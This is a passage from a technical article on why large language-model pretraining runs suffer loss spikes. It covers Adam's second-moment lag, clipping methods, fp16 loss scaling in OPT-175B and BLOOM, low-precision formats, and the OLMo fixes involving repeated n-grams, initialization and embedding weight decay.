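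The comparison between models also can't isolate the cause, because depth, width, batch size and learning rate all varied. The theory does not explain why the loss recovers after some spikes but settles at a higher level after others, and the researchers leave that question open.

### Steps too large for the curvature

A step can also be too large because the loss surface is steeply curved. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the weight's distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. Its gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $\theta$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step carries the weight past the minimum and leaves it farther away than before, so the weight swings back and forth in ever larger steps.

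A model with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable. Under Adam, the sharpness that counts is the one calculated after dividing by the square root of the second moment. Momentum raises the limit to

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

which is $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1 = 0.9$. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, measured this rescaled sharpness in networks trained on the full dataset at every step. It rose to the limit and then hovered there, a regime known as the edge of stability.

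At the edge of stability, Adam can move into more sharply curved regions because its denominator adapts, whereas plain gradient descent cannot. The unscaled sharpness usually kept rising under Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam's ability to enter these regions, together with the higher stability limit that comes from momentum, may be why it is so forgiving.

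Hovering at the stability limit produces only small oscillations. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* explains large spikes by also accounting for the lag in Adam's second-moment estimate, $v$. In its simplest experiment, Adam minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which has a constant curvature of 1 and involves no data. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the gradient shrinks and $v$ shrinks after it, so the effective learning rate $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ rises. The loss spikes when that rate reaches about 38.

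With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, one run crossed the limit at step 782 and its gradients began to grow. But they were too small to affect the second moment, which kept falling by about 1% a step. The second moment didn't start rising until step 845, and the loss then recovered. With $\beta_2$ lowered to 0.5 and $\beta_1$ to 0.6, the second moment responded immediately and the run only oscillated.

A similar pattern appeared in a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and less often with lower values. Gradient norms had fallen in some layers before the spike that was examined closely, and the curvature along the gradient passed the limit as that spike began.

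The analysis also bears on the K2-Horizon team's suggestion that a falling learning rate suppresses late spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* proves that, for the one-weight problem without momentum, a gradually falling learning rate cannot keep Adam stable if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1, because the second moment also shrinks, eventually faster than the learning rate. This probably matters less for real pretraining, where batch noise keeps gradients from fading to zero and $\beta_2$ is often 0.95. The paper notes that its proofs cover only one dimension and that changes in the loss surface probably contribute to spikes in large models.

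### Where the accounts disagree

In all these accounts, small gradients can lead to a spike by making Adam's denominator small, so that a later update is too large. Several of the experiments also suggest that the first layers of the model are involved.

The accounts differ on what triggers the spike. Molybog and colleagues theorize that a vulnerable layer spikes only when it meets an unusual batch, which would explain why skipping batches can help. In the curvature account, the shrinking second moment can cause a spike on its own, even with no data at all. Different batches might delay such a spike by a few steps but would not normally prevent it.

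The two explanations also lead to opposite advice about $\epsilon$. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it so that layers with tiny gradients keep updating, and the OLMo 2 team did lower it. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* reports that raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at the start of a spike stopped the spike, because a large $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator from getting too small. That experiment used a two-layer network, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is large enough to switch off most of Adam's scaling, but the two proposals still can't both be right for the same spike.

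Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 reduces spikes in experiments, but lower values don't always eliminate them. The K2-Horizon runs used 0.95 and had 1,316 spike episodes, including those in erased branches. At that setting, the lag in Adam's second-moment estimate can hardly lengthen a step on its own, so those spikes probably require another factor, such as gradients that point in similar directions over time, a layer whose gradients rise from below $\epsilon$, or a sharp rise in curvature.

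A good way to separate these explanations would be to save the weights and Adam's running averages shortly before a known spike, then resume several times with one change each:

- different batches, to see whether the spike needs particular text
- a lower or higher $\epsilon$
- a second moment recalculated from only the most recent gradients

If the spike still occurred with new batches and began when the curvature crossed the limit, that would support the curvature explanation. If it disappeared with new batches or a lower $\epsilon$, that would support the stalled-layer theory. If it disappeared only when the second moment was recalculated, that would suggest the lag caused it.

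None of these papers reports that comparison. Measuring curvature also takes a lot of compute, and *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* lists compute as an obstacle to working with models well beyond 200 million parameters. But branching from a checkpoint would be feasible for a lab that already had the run, and it would show whether the batch or the optimizer's state matters more, even without the curvature measurement.

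### Why clipping the whole gradient can miss one layer

Most of these runs clip the global gradient norm, which combines the gradients of every layer, so a large increase in one small layer's gradients may barely change it. Suppose one layer's gradient norm is usually 0.001 and that of the rest of the model is 0.5. If the layer's gradients grow a hundredfold, the global norm rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, and a clipping threshold of 1 has no effect. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the layer's updates would be about 6.5 times their normal size ten steps later.

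Clipping can be insufficient even when it takes effect. If the same layer's gradient norm jumps to 10, clipping scales the whole gradient down to a norm of 1, nearly all of it from that layer. The layer's gradient is still about a thousand times larger than usual, and Adam's update depends on the gradient's size relative to past gradients. Clipping also reduces the healthy layers' gradients to a tenth of their original size.

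In the 546B model, Molybog and colleagues measured gradient norms that were orders of magnitude smaller in the early layers than in later ones. An adaptive clipping threshold like ZClip's can also miss a jump in such small gradients if it tracks only the global norm.

Global gradient clipping is still useful. In the CLIP experiments, clipping at a norm of 1 removed the spikes, but clipping at 2 did not. Global clipping works best when the unstable layer contributes a large part of the total gradient norm.

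### Update clipping and momentum reset

Update clipping acts on the mismatch itself. The method comes from an earlier optimizer called AdaFactor, and Wortsman and colleagues added it to AdamW under the name StableAdamW. For each weight matrix, it replaces the learning rate with

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\max(1,\ \mathrm{RMS}_t)}$$

The step size stays the same when the squared gradients match their running average, but shrinks for the whole matrix when they are far larger. In the one-weight example, the update ten steps after the jump would be 0.69 times its normal size instead of 4.9 times.

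In the largest CLIP model, StableAdamW removed the spikes and gave better accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, than either clipping the global norm or lowering $\beta_2$. Once the spikes were under control, $\beta_2 = 0.99$, which averages squared gradients over more steps, tended to do better than lower values. But these were short runs meant for comparing methods, and update clipping failed when Marin's developers tried it on their 32B model.

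One weakness of the rule is that it averages over a whole matrix. If only 1% of the weights have the tenfold jump in the example, $\mathrm{RMS}_t$ on the first step is about 1.4. The rule then needlessly shrinks the updates to the other 99%, and the affected weights still get updates about 1.3 times their normal size.

*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines individual weights, mainly after a large gradient, which stays in the running averages for both moments. In a simulation with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, one outlier affected the first moment for about 50 steps and the second for more than 200. This is the reverse of the lag, since the second moment is now too large and makes later steps too small.

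SPAM (Spike-Aware Adam with Momentum Reset) sets both averages to zero every 500 steps, then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps. Between resets, if a weight has $g^2/v > 5000$, SPAM reduces its gradient to $\sqrt{5000\,v}$ while keeping the sign. This limit is about 71 times the square root of the second moment, so SPAM would leave the tenfold jump in the worked example unchanged, while StableAdamW reacts to it immediately.

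Huang and colleagues compared optimizers on small language models with the LLaMA architecture. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model size | Adam | Adam, global norm clipped at 1 | Adafactor | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 34.09 | 33.33 | 32.57 | 30.46 |
| 130M | 24.91 | 24.88 | 23.98 | 23.36 |
| 350M | 18.77 | 18.51 | 17.74 | 17.42 |
| 1B | 16.13 | 15.22 | 15.19 | 14.66 |

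SPAM did best at every size, but at 1B ordinary clipping achieved about 60% of SPAM's improvement in loss over Adam, compared with about 20% at 60M. The table doesn't include Adam with a lower $\beta_2$, which would have been a useful baseline because it is the easiest remedy to apply.

In tests on the 130M model, resetting much more or less often than every 500 steps made the results worse, and leaving out the warmup after each reset made them considerably worse. A very low clipping threshold also hurt the results, probably because it altered ordinary gradients.

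In a separate experiment on the 60M model, Huang and colleagues set the outlying gradients to zero and the final perplexity improved, which is better evidence that the outliers themselves are harmful. But their runs had frequent small bumps in the loss and no severe spikes. SPAM therefore improved perplexity on fairly stable runs of at most 11.6 billion tokens, and it is not yet known whether it would prevent the wide spikes that force teams to roll back much larger models.

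## Half-precision training and manual corrections in OPT-175B and BLOOM

The calculations so far have treated gradients as exact numbers. In a real run the hardware rounds them, usually to 16 bits, and the rounding can destabilize training by itself. OPT-175B and BigScience's 104B trial, both from late 2021, used a 16-bit format called fp16. Meta's engineers needed about two months of manual corrections to finish OPT-175B, and the 104B trial never trained stably. BLOOM then used a different format, bf16, and had a single spike. fp16 was probably part of the problem, but BLOOM's training also differed in several other ways.

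### fp16 and bf16

A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a standard 32-bit one, and modern GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range (how large or small a number can be), and the fraction bits set the precision. The personal blog post *lessons from opt logbook* lists how each format splits its bits, and the other columns follow from that split.

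| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.001 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.008 |

fp16 can hold numbers somewhat smaller than 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ with fewer digits, but anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero, and gradients can easily be that small. At the other end, anything much above 65,504 becomes infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives an undefined result, which then spreads through every calculation that uses it. bf16 has the range of a 32-bit number, so it largely avoids both problems, at the cost of precision.

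Neither 16-bit format is well suited to storing the weights, so mixed-precision training usually keeps a 32-bit copy for the optimizer to update and does most of its multiplication in 16 bits. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) kept Adam's running averages in 32 bits but stored the weights only in fp16.

That choice could make small updates disappear. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring fp16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart. OPT-175B's planned schedule ended at a learning rate of 0.000012. If the gradients are mostly noise, a typical Adam update is about 0.23 times the learning rate, or 0.0000028. This is less than half the gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value. In bf16 the gap is eight times wider, and even a typical update at OPT-175B's peak learning rate would be lost to rounding. A bf16 run therefore needs the 32-bit copy even more than an fp16 run does.

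### How the loss scale moves

Loss scaling keeps small fp16 gradients from rounding to zero. The program multiplies the loss by a factor $S$ before backpropagation, which multiplies every gradient by $S$. It then divides the gradients by $S$ in 32-bit arithmetic before the optimizer uses them. With $S = 65{,}536$, a gradient of $10^{-8}$ becomes 0.00066 and no longer rounds to zero, but a gradient of 2 becomes 131,072, which is too large for fp16.

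The best value of $S$ changes during training, so most programs adjust it automatically. In a typical scheme, the program skips the update and halves $S$ whenever a gradient is infinite or undefined. After a set number of steps without a skip, often 2,000, it doubles $S$. Occasional skipped updates are therefore normal.

If $G$ is the largest gradient value that occurs during backpropagation, $S$ has to satisfy

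$$S \times G \le 65{,}504$$

When $G$ is 0.5, $S$ can stay at 65,536. If $G$ rises to 1,000, $S$ has to fall to 64, which takes ten halvings and ten skipped updates. At $S = 1$, the scaling has no effect. A value below 1 means that some gradients were too large for fp16 even without scaling, or that the infinity appeared earlier, while the model was computing its predictions. Lowering $S$ can't fix the second problem, because the program applies $S$ only after computing the loss. If every batch overflows in this way, the program keeps halving $S$ toward zero and the weights stop changing.

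A collapsing loss scale is therefore a symptom of values growing somewhere in the model, but it can also harm training. At $S = 1$, every gradient below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero, and Molybog and colleagues describe early layers whose gradients fall well below that. Those layers would get no signal from the data until the scale recovered.

Averaging gradients across GPUs creates a similar problem. If 1,000 GPUs each hold a gradient of 100, their sum is 100,000, which overflows even though the average would fit. Dividing by 1,000 first avoids this, but small gradients may then round to zero. Zhang and colleagues instead divided by the square root of the number of GPUs before the sum and again after it.

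### False starts before the OPT-175B run

Unofficial minutes by Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, record Susan Zhang's talk about the project at a 2022 workshop. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that the model needed 33 days of continuous training, which left them about two months to settle the design.

The engineers spent the first month on about ten false starts. They changed the weight decay, the clipping threshold and other settings, and often changed them back. One problem turned out to be a bug in the code that splits layers across GPUs. Changing the learning rate or training data would not have fixed it, and a software bug can look much like any other instability on a loss curve.

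Run 11 was the first attempt at full training. The engineers lowered the clipping threshold from 1.5 to 1.0, but the run became unstable within a few hundred steps. Skipping batches whose gradient norm exceeded 1.0 helped little. In a single restart, they then moved to new data, doubled the weight decay to 0.1 and lowered $\beta_2$ from 0.98 to 0.95. They also tried training without clipping, then restored it and cut the learning rate to 0.00006.

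The engineers then replaced the GeLU activation function with ReLU. A common way of computing GeLU involves cubing the input, and the cube overflows in fp16 once the input passes about 40. ReLU avoids this because it only sets negative numbers to zero. They also rearranged a multiplication so that, instead of multiplying a product by $n$, they multiplied each of its two factors by $\sqrt n$ beforehand, which gives the same result. BigScience made the same kind of change to its attention scores.

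Run 12 was still unstable, and Teague notes that the loss scale often fell before the instability appeared. The loss scale may therefore give a more useful warning than the gradient norm in K2-Horizon, which gave a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. But the minutes don't record how early the fall began, or how often the loss scale fell without a spike.

### Corrections during the OPT-175B run

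Before training began, Zhang and colleagues dropped several subsets of the Pile, a large public text collection, partly because those subsets tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Testing at that size took little compute and was reasonable if the same text also causes spikes in a model more than a hundred times larger, but they do not say whether anyone checked this.

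The loss diverged repeatedly during training. The engineers' main response was to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. They had noticed that, around the time of a divergence, the loss scale crashed toward zero and the activations (outputs) of the final layer grew sharply. So they chose checkpoints at which the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. This probably took some trial and error, because how the activations changed depended on what happened after training resumed.

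| Change during the run | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint and lower learning rate | The run recovered and continued |
| Clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.3, early in training | Helped with stability |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) in place of AdamW | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back |
| Loss scale reset | Recovered some divergences but not all |
| Newer version of Megatron, the software that splits the model across GPUs | Less pressure on the activations, and faster training |

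The loss scale reset is the most informative entry because it doesn't change the model, the data or the learning rate. If nothing else changed at those restarts, the recoveries suggest that the low loss scale was itself interfering with training, perhaps by rounding small gradients to zero. The divergences that a reset didn't fix presumably had another cause. The Megatron upgrade also suggests that implementation details mattered, though the paper doesn't say which part of the new code helped.

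The lower clipping threshold probably helped because it also clips batches with gradient norms between 0.3 and 1.0, which keeps them from outweighing batches with smaller gradients in Adam's averages.

The SGD experiment's failure was unsurprising. SGD avoids Adam's lag, but it applies the same learning rate to every weight, so a rate that is safe for layers with large gradients may barely change the weights in other layers.

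OPT-175B's peak learning rate may have been set too high. It was listed as 0.00012, higher than for the 13B, 30B and 66B models in the same family, although developers usually lower the rate as models grow. The repeated cuts could then have been correcting the original choice. However, according to Teague, the 66B model was even less stable than the 175B model, despite having a lower peak of 0.00008 and the same batch size.

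Zhang and colleagues also show that the changes to the learning rate clearly affected validation perplexity, meaning perplexity on text outside the training data. A drop in perplexity after a cut is weak evidence that the cut was a good idea. Loss usually falls for a while after the learning rate is cut because the weights fluctuate less, and cutting too early can slow the rest of the run.

### What the restart counts cover

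The number of restarts in OPT-175B's training is a poor measure of its instability, because hardware failures caused many of them. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. From the difference between these numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimate that hardware failures also caused more than 70 automatic restarts. That brings the estimated total to at least 105 hardware-related restarts, or nearly two a day.

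The paper does not report how many times training was restarted after a divergence. Its learning-rate graph shows many of the interventions, but a cut in the rate is not the same as a restart, and some restarts changed other settings. A comparison with K2-Horizon's published rollback counts would require a new count from the logbook, with a rule for identifying restarts that followed a divergence.

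### The 104B trial

BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, ran its 104B trial on V100 GPUs, which lack hardware support for bf16. It uploaded training metrics to *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) from 24 September and was still adding data on 30 November.

The starting weights were an early concern. The program draws them at random from a distribution centred on zero, and if the distribution is too wide, activations and gradients can start out too large. BigScience set its standard deviation to

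$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{5 \times 11{,}600}} \approx 0.0059$$

where 11,600 is the width of the model, the number of entries in each token's vector. For the last weight matrix in each attention and feed-forward block, the program divided this by $\sqrt{2L}$, with $L$ the number of layers, so that the many blocks of a deep model would not add up to a huge signal. The team credited the narrower distribution with a huge improvement in stability, but the trial still failed.

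The team also tried a longer warmup, a different ratio of width to depth, and a curriculum that changed the training examples over time. They lowered $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95, a change supported by both theory and the CLIP experiments. None of these changes was enough to produce a stable run.

In experiment 11, halving the peak learning rate from 0.00006 to 0.00003 worked better. The model trained until about iteration 11,500, when a huge spike began, and the loss took roughly 2,000 more iterations to return to its earlier level. The team then put the experiment on hold and tried other approaches. Some branches that teams abandon much sooner, such as the K2-Horizon branch whose loss peaked at 5.4, might also have recovered if training had continued, although waiting could use more compute than going back to an earlier checkpoint.

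The 104B model usually did not recover from large spikes. The team typically returned to the last checkpoint before the instability and skipped the data from the unstable iterations, in one case 8,401 to 8,800. By default, Megatron does not allow changes to the learning-rate schedule once training has begun, so lowering the rate at a restart required an override option.

The team also tried changing the random seed, which usually just moved the problem to another point in training. This doesn't rule out the data as the cause, because a batch that caused trouble by itself would do so wherever it appeared in the new order. But it suggests that avoiding one bad stretch of data would not have been enough, and it fits the view that the model was already vulnerable.

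### Scaling attention scores before multiplying

BigScience's change to the attention calculation shows how two formulas that are equal on paper can behave differently in fp16. An attention score measures how relevant one token is to another. The model computes it from a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, each with $d$ entries:

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose $d = 128$ and every entry of $q$ and $k$ is 28. The product $q \cdot k$ is then 100,352, which is too large for fp16. If the program stores the product before dividing it by $\sqrt{128}$ (about 11.3), it stores infinity, even though the divided score, about 8,870, would fit.

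The remedy is to shrink both vectors first:

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt[4]{d}} \cdot \frac{k}{\sqrt[4]{d}} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt d}$$

Each entry becomes about 8.3, and their product is 8,870. The change adds almost no computation and can only make overflow less likely. But a score of 8,870 still indicates a problem, since a difference of a few tens between scores is enough to put nearly all of a model's attention on one token. Reordering the calculation prevents the infinity but doesn't stop the scores from growing.

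### What changed for BLOOM

The finished 176-billion-parameter BLOOM differed from the trial in at least four ways that could affect stability:

- It used bf16 instead of fp16.
- Its training text was much cleaner. *BLOOM* describes the corpus, called ROOTS, as hundreds of sources in 46 natural and 13 programming languages.
- It applied layer normalization to each token's embedding before the first layer.
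- Its starting weights had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(3 \times 14{,}336)}$, or about 0.0048, where 14,336 is the width of the model.

The third change rescales the entries of each embedding to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then multiplies and shifts them by learned amounts:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of the embedding $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, one of each per entry. After this step, no token enters the first layer with a vector far larger or smaller than the rest. BigScience took the idea from bitsandbytes, a software library for low-precision training. The normalization has its own weights, so a team can't add it partway through training to rescue a run.

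BLOOM's new formula for starting weights narrowed their distribution by only about 9%, since the 104B model's formula would have given a standard deviation of 0.0053 at BLOOM's width. The rest of the difference between the two models' starting weights came from BLOOM being wider. Developers of an earlier 530-billion-parameter model had used the same formula as BLOOM. Later work on OLMo tested starting weights and embeddings more directly.

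### Which change worked

According to *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, fp16 and dirty data were the two main obstacles in the 104B trial, and bf16, cleaner data and embedding normalization together made "all the difference". This is an informed judgement by someone who worked on both models. However, the record doesn't show how much each change helped, because the changes were made together and BLOOM was trained only once. Testing every combination of four changes would take 16 runs, and even removing one change at a time would take four more runs of a 176-billion-parameter model. Small models would be a poor substitute if the failure only appears at large scale.

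Other evidence supports fp16 as an important cause. The loss scale kept collapsing before OPT-175B's instabilities, and resetting it sometimes helped. BLOOM also finished training with a peak learning rate of 0.00006, the same rate that BigScience had halved in the 104B trial. At the workshop, Zhang called it an oversight that OPT-175B had not used bf16, which its newer A100 GPUs supported.

OPT-175B also shows that training in fp16 can succeed, since it finished in that format without embedding normalization and with different data, though only through constant intervention. Bf16 doesn't prevent spikes either. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on TPUs, which are built around bf16 rather than fp16, and Teague records that it had periodic spikes, which its developers associated with particular batches. Bf16's wider range removes overflow as a cause of spikes, but Adam can still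 take steps that are too large.

In the 104B trial, embedding normalization helped considerably with spikes from which training otherwise could not recover. But those experiments used fp16, and the BLOOM team later acknowledged that bf16 might have made the normalization unnecessary.

If so, BLOOM may have lost some performance to an unnecessary normalization layer. In separate tests to choose BLOOM's design, BigScience trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 112 billion tokens each and measured their zero-shot performance, meaning their performance on tasks without being shown examples. Adding normalization after the embedding lowered the average score significantly, by roughly one percentage point. The effect at 176 billion parameters is unknown. The team had just spent months on a model that would not train and had one chance at the full-size run, so it was sensible to accept a small loss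 of performance to reduce the risk of instability. That reasoning is weaker support for using the same design in later bf16 models.

### Newer 8-bit and 4-bit formats

bf16 has since become the usual 16-bit format for pretraining, so the loss-scale crashes of 2021 are mostly history. The problem of range has come back with smaller formats. A common 8-bit format, E4M3, has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus the negatives.

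Programs again use scale factors, but now each group of numbers gets its own. A single large value can cause smaller values in its group to round to zero. If the program scales a group so that its largest entry becomes 6 in the 4-bit format, this happens to every entry less than a twenty-fourth as large. In 8-bit experiments with CLIP in 2023, large models diverged when each whole matrix had a single scale, while models with finer scaling did about as well as with bf16. Newer formats use even smaller groups, with a separate scale for every 16 or 32 numbers.

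Short tests can miss the resulting instability. In a 2025 conference paper, Maxim Fishman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 8-bit precision on up to 2 trillion tokens, and it became unstable only after about 200 billion. They traced the problem to SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two signals. Over long training, the weights behind the two signals aligned, so large values multiplied each other and exceeded the format's range. They restored stability by changing how SwiGLU's output was scaled.

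In 2025, Huangyuan Su and colleagues trained nearly a thousand language models in formats that give each block of 32 numbers a shared scale. They saw sudden, unpredictable instabilities, especially in runs with more compute. Experiments on a smaller stand-in model suggested that rounding the layer-normalization weights and a small share of the activations caused the instabilities by biasing the gradients. The layer-normalization weights tend to be close in value, so a whole block can round to the same number. Raising the precision partway through training prevented or delayed the divergence. A scale factor alone would not fix this kind of failure, because it comes from lost precision.

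Low precision can still work at scale. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication for its 671-billion-parameter V3 model in 8 bits and reported no irrecoverable loss spikes or rollbacks. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, with a loss close to that of an 8-bit run. It kept some of the most sensitive layers in bf16 and rounded gradients randomly, which preserves small values on average instead of always rounding them to zero.

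## Repeated text, initialization and embeddings in the OLMo runs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its first OLMo models in bf16, so fp16 overflow can't explain their loss spikes. Its researchers looked for the causes with test runs that changed one or two settings at a time, which the OPT-175B engineers had little time to do. They found that repeated text in the training data, a poor choice of starting weights, and embeddings that shrank during training all contributed.

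### The first 7B models

*OLMo* (2024) describes the first generation of OLMo models. Ai2 trained the 7B models with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a warmup of 5,000 steps and a weight decay of 0.1. It clipped gradients at 1.0, but only after the warmup. It trained on two clusters, one with AMD GPUs and one with NVIDIA GPUs, to check that its code worked on both. It shuffled the training text the same way for every run.

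Only one of the two 7B runs, Twin-2T, spiked repeatedly. In a note beside the run's published metrics, *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, Ai2 calls these "fast spikes" and says it let the run continue because the loss always recovered. Ai2 came to believe that a bad random initialization of the weights caused the spikes.

That is plausible, since both runs used the same text in the same order. But the batch sizes and hardware also differed, and Ai2 does not describe repeating a run with new starting weights, which would have tested the explanation directly. A "bad" initialization could also mean either an unlucky draw from a sound distribution or a distribution that makes instability likely. Ai2 later tested the second possibility.

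By 2 trillion tokens, the runs on the two clusters had nearly identical scores on Ai2's evaluation suite. The fast spikes therefore had no obvious effect on benchmark performance, though an average over eight tasks could hide a small drop.

### What went wrong in OLMo-0424

For the next generation, OLMo-0424, Ai2 doubled the training sequence length to 4,096 tokens. It also capped the entries of the query, key and value vectors at 8 to improve stability. The loss still spiked, and the gradient norm spiked more often.

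Walsh and colleagues also saw the gradient norm climb slowly over the whole run, and spikes became more frequent as it climbed. They concluded that the two problems together would eventually make training diverge, and they ruled out training larger models with the same recipe. Their search for remedies produced the recipe for OLMo 2.

### Repeated n-grams

Walsh and colleagues inspected the batches where spikes occurred and often found the same n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) repeated many times in a row. But a sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or in one ordering of the data and not after a reshuffle. Sequences associated with spikes also appeared in batches without spikes.

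Ai2 responded by filtering its data before training to remove every document in which an n-gram of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times. Such a repeat takes up at least 32 tokens for a single token and at least 416 tokens, about a tenth of a training sequence, for a 13-token phrase. As a second safeguard, the training program checked for such sequences while loading data and excluded them from the loss.

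In a comparison of two runs, this masking removed many but not all of the gradient spikes, and it did not reduce the slow climb in the gradient norm. Walsh and colleagues show both curves but give no spike scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

Repetition may matter because it stops gradients from cancelling. If 4,096 tokens each contribute a gradient of similar size in an unrelated direction, their average is only 1/64 as large as a single contribution, because $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, whereas the average doesn't shrink if they all point the same way. This would do harm only when the model predicts the repeated text badly, since correct, confident predictions produce tiny gradients. A model usually picks up a repeating pattern after a few copies, which may be why most such passages are harmless.

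Later evidence that bad text causes spikes is weaker. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a small, fully documented training run, reports that gradient clipping affected only 0.16% of steps after warmup, always one step at a time. It describes these isolated jumps in the gradient norm as consistent with batches that contain few distinct tokens or have some other anomaly. It infers this from the shape of the jumps, so it adds little to the OLMo experiment, in which the researchers changed how the program treated the text.

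### Starting weights and the growth exponent

OLMo-0424 drew its starting weights from distributions that depended on the layer. Matrices that read a block's input had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's width. Matrices that wrote the block's output had

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,d\,\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the layer's number. At a width of 4,096, this gives 0.011 in layer 1 and 0.002 in layer 32. The 104B trial used a similar idea but divided by the total number of layers, so all its output matrices started equally small.

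OLMo 2 uses a standard deviation of 0.02 for every weight, whatever the layer. To compare the two schemes, Walsh and colleagues created models with random weights and fed each one 50 documents. They recorded the activations at the first and last layers, along with the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations, and averaged each set over documents and positions. This gave a vector $v$ for the first layer and $v'$ for the last. The growth exponent is

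$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n_{\text{layers}}}\,\log\frac{\lVert v'\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of zero means the signal is the same size at both ends of the model. Otherwise it changes by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per layer on average, and those factors multiply:

| $\lambda$ | Change over 16 layers | Change over 32 layers | Change over 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| 0.05 | 2.2× | 5.0× | 25× |
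| 0.10 | 5.0× | 25× | 602× |

A change of about 10% per layer is tolerable in a shallow network but serious in a deep one. Gradients travel from the last layer back to the first, so with a $\lambda$ of 0.10 in a 32-layer model, the gradient reaching the first layer is 25 times weaker than the gradient at the last. In the stalled-layer theory that Molybog and colleagues proposed, spikes begin with weak gradients in the early layers.

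OLMo 2's scheme gave exponents closer to zero than OLMo-0424's at every width tested, up to the full 7B model's width of 4,096. The measurement covers a model only before its first training step, and spikes come later. It also averages the vectors before taking their length, so it captures only the part of the signal that different documents share.

In a more direct training test, Walsh and colleagues first set up a run that spiked quickly, mainly by shortening the warmup, and then changed the starting weights. The loss spikes disappeared, along with most of the jumps in the gradient norm. The model learned slightly more slowly, but the team compensated with other settings.

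Step size may explain part of this result. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the weight's size. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a full-sized step equals 15% of a typical weight of 0.002 but 1.5% of a weight of 0.02. The weights in the last layers of OLMo-0424 could therefore change very fast relative to their size, and a short warmup would lead to full-sized steps sooner.

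### Shrinking embeddings and growing gradients

At OLMo's peak learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 multiplies every weight by $1 - 0.00003$ at each step. If a token doesn't appear, its embedding gets no gradient and would lose 26% of its length in 10,000 such steps and 95% in 100,000. Common tokens get regular updates that can offset the decay.

Walsh and colleagues trained one model with weight decay on the embeddings and one without. With decay, the embeddings gradually shrank and the gradient norm rose. The spike score was 0.16 with decay and 0.092 without it. OLMo-0424 also had weight decay on its embeddings, and of the causes they tested, this one best matches the slow climb in that model's gradient norm.

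The connection comes from the normalization layers, which rescale their input to a fixed size and so magnify small inputs. Suppose the entries of a vector have a standard deviation of 1 and one of them changes by 0.01. The normalized output also changes by about 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the layer multiplies everything by ten, so the same input change alters the output by about 0.1. Backpropagation through the layer multiplies gradients by the same factor.

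Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, worked this out for layer normalization. For an input $x$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, the matrix of derivatives is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma_x}\left(I - \frac{zz^\top}{d}\right), \qquad z = \frac{x}{\sigma_x}$$

They drop the second term because its entries are tiny in a wide model. That step is not rigorous, since the term cancels any change along $x$. But changes in all other directions are still multiplied by $1/\sigma_x$, so their conclusion holds.

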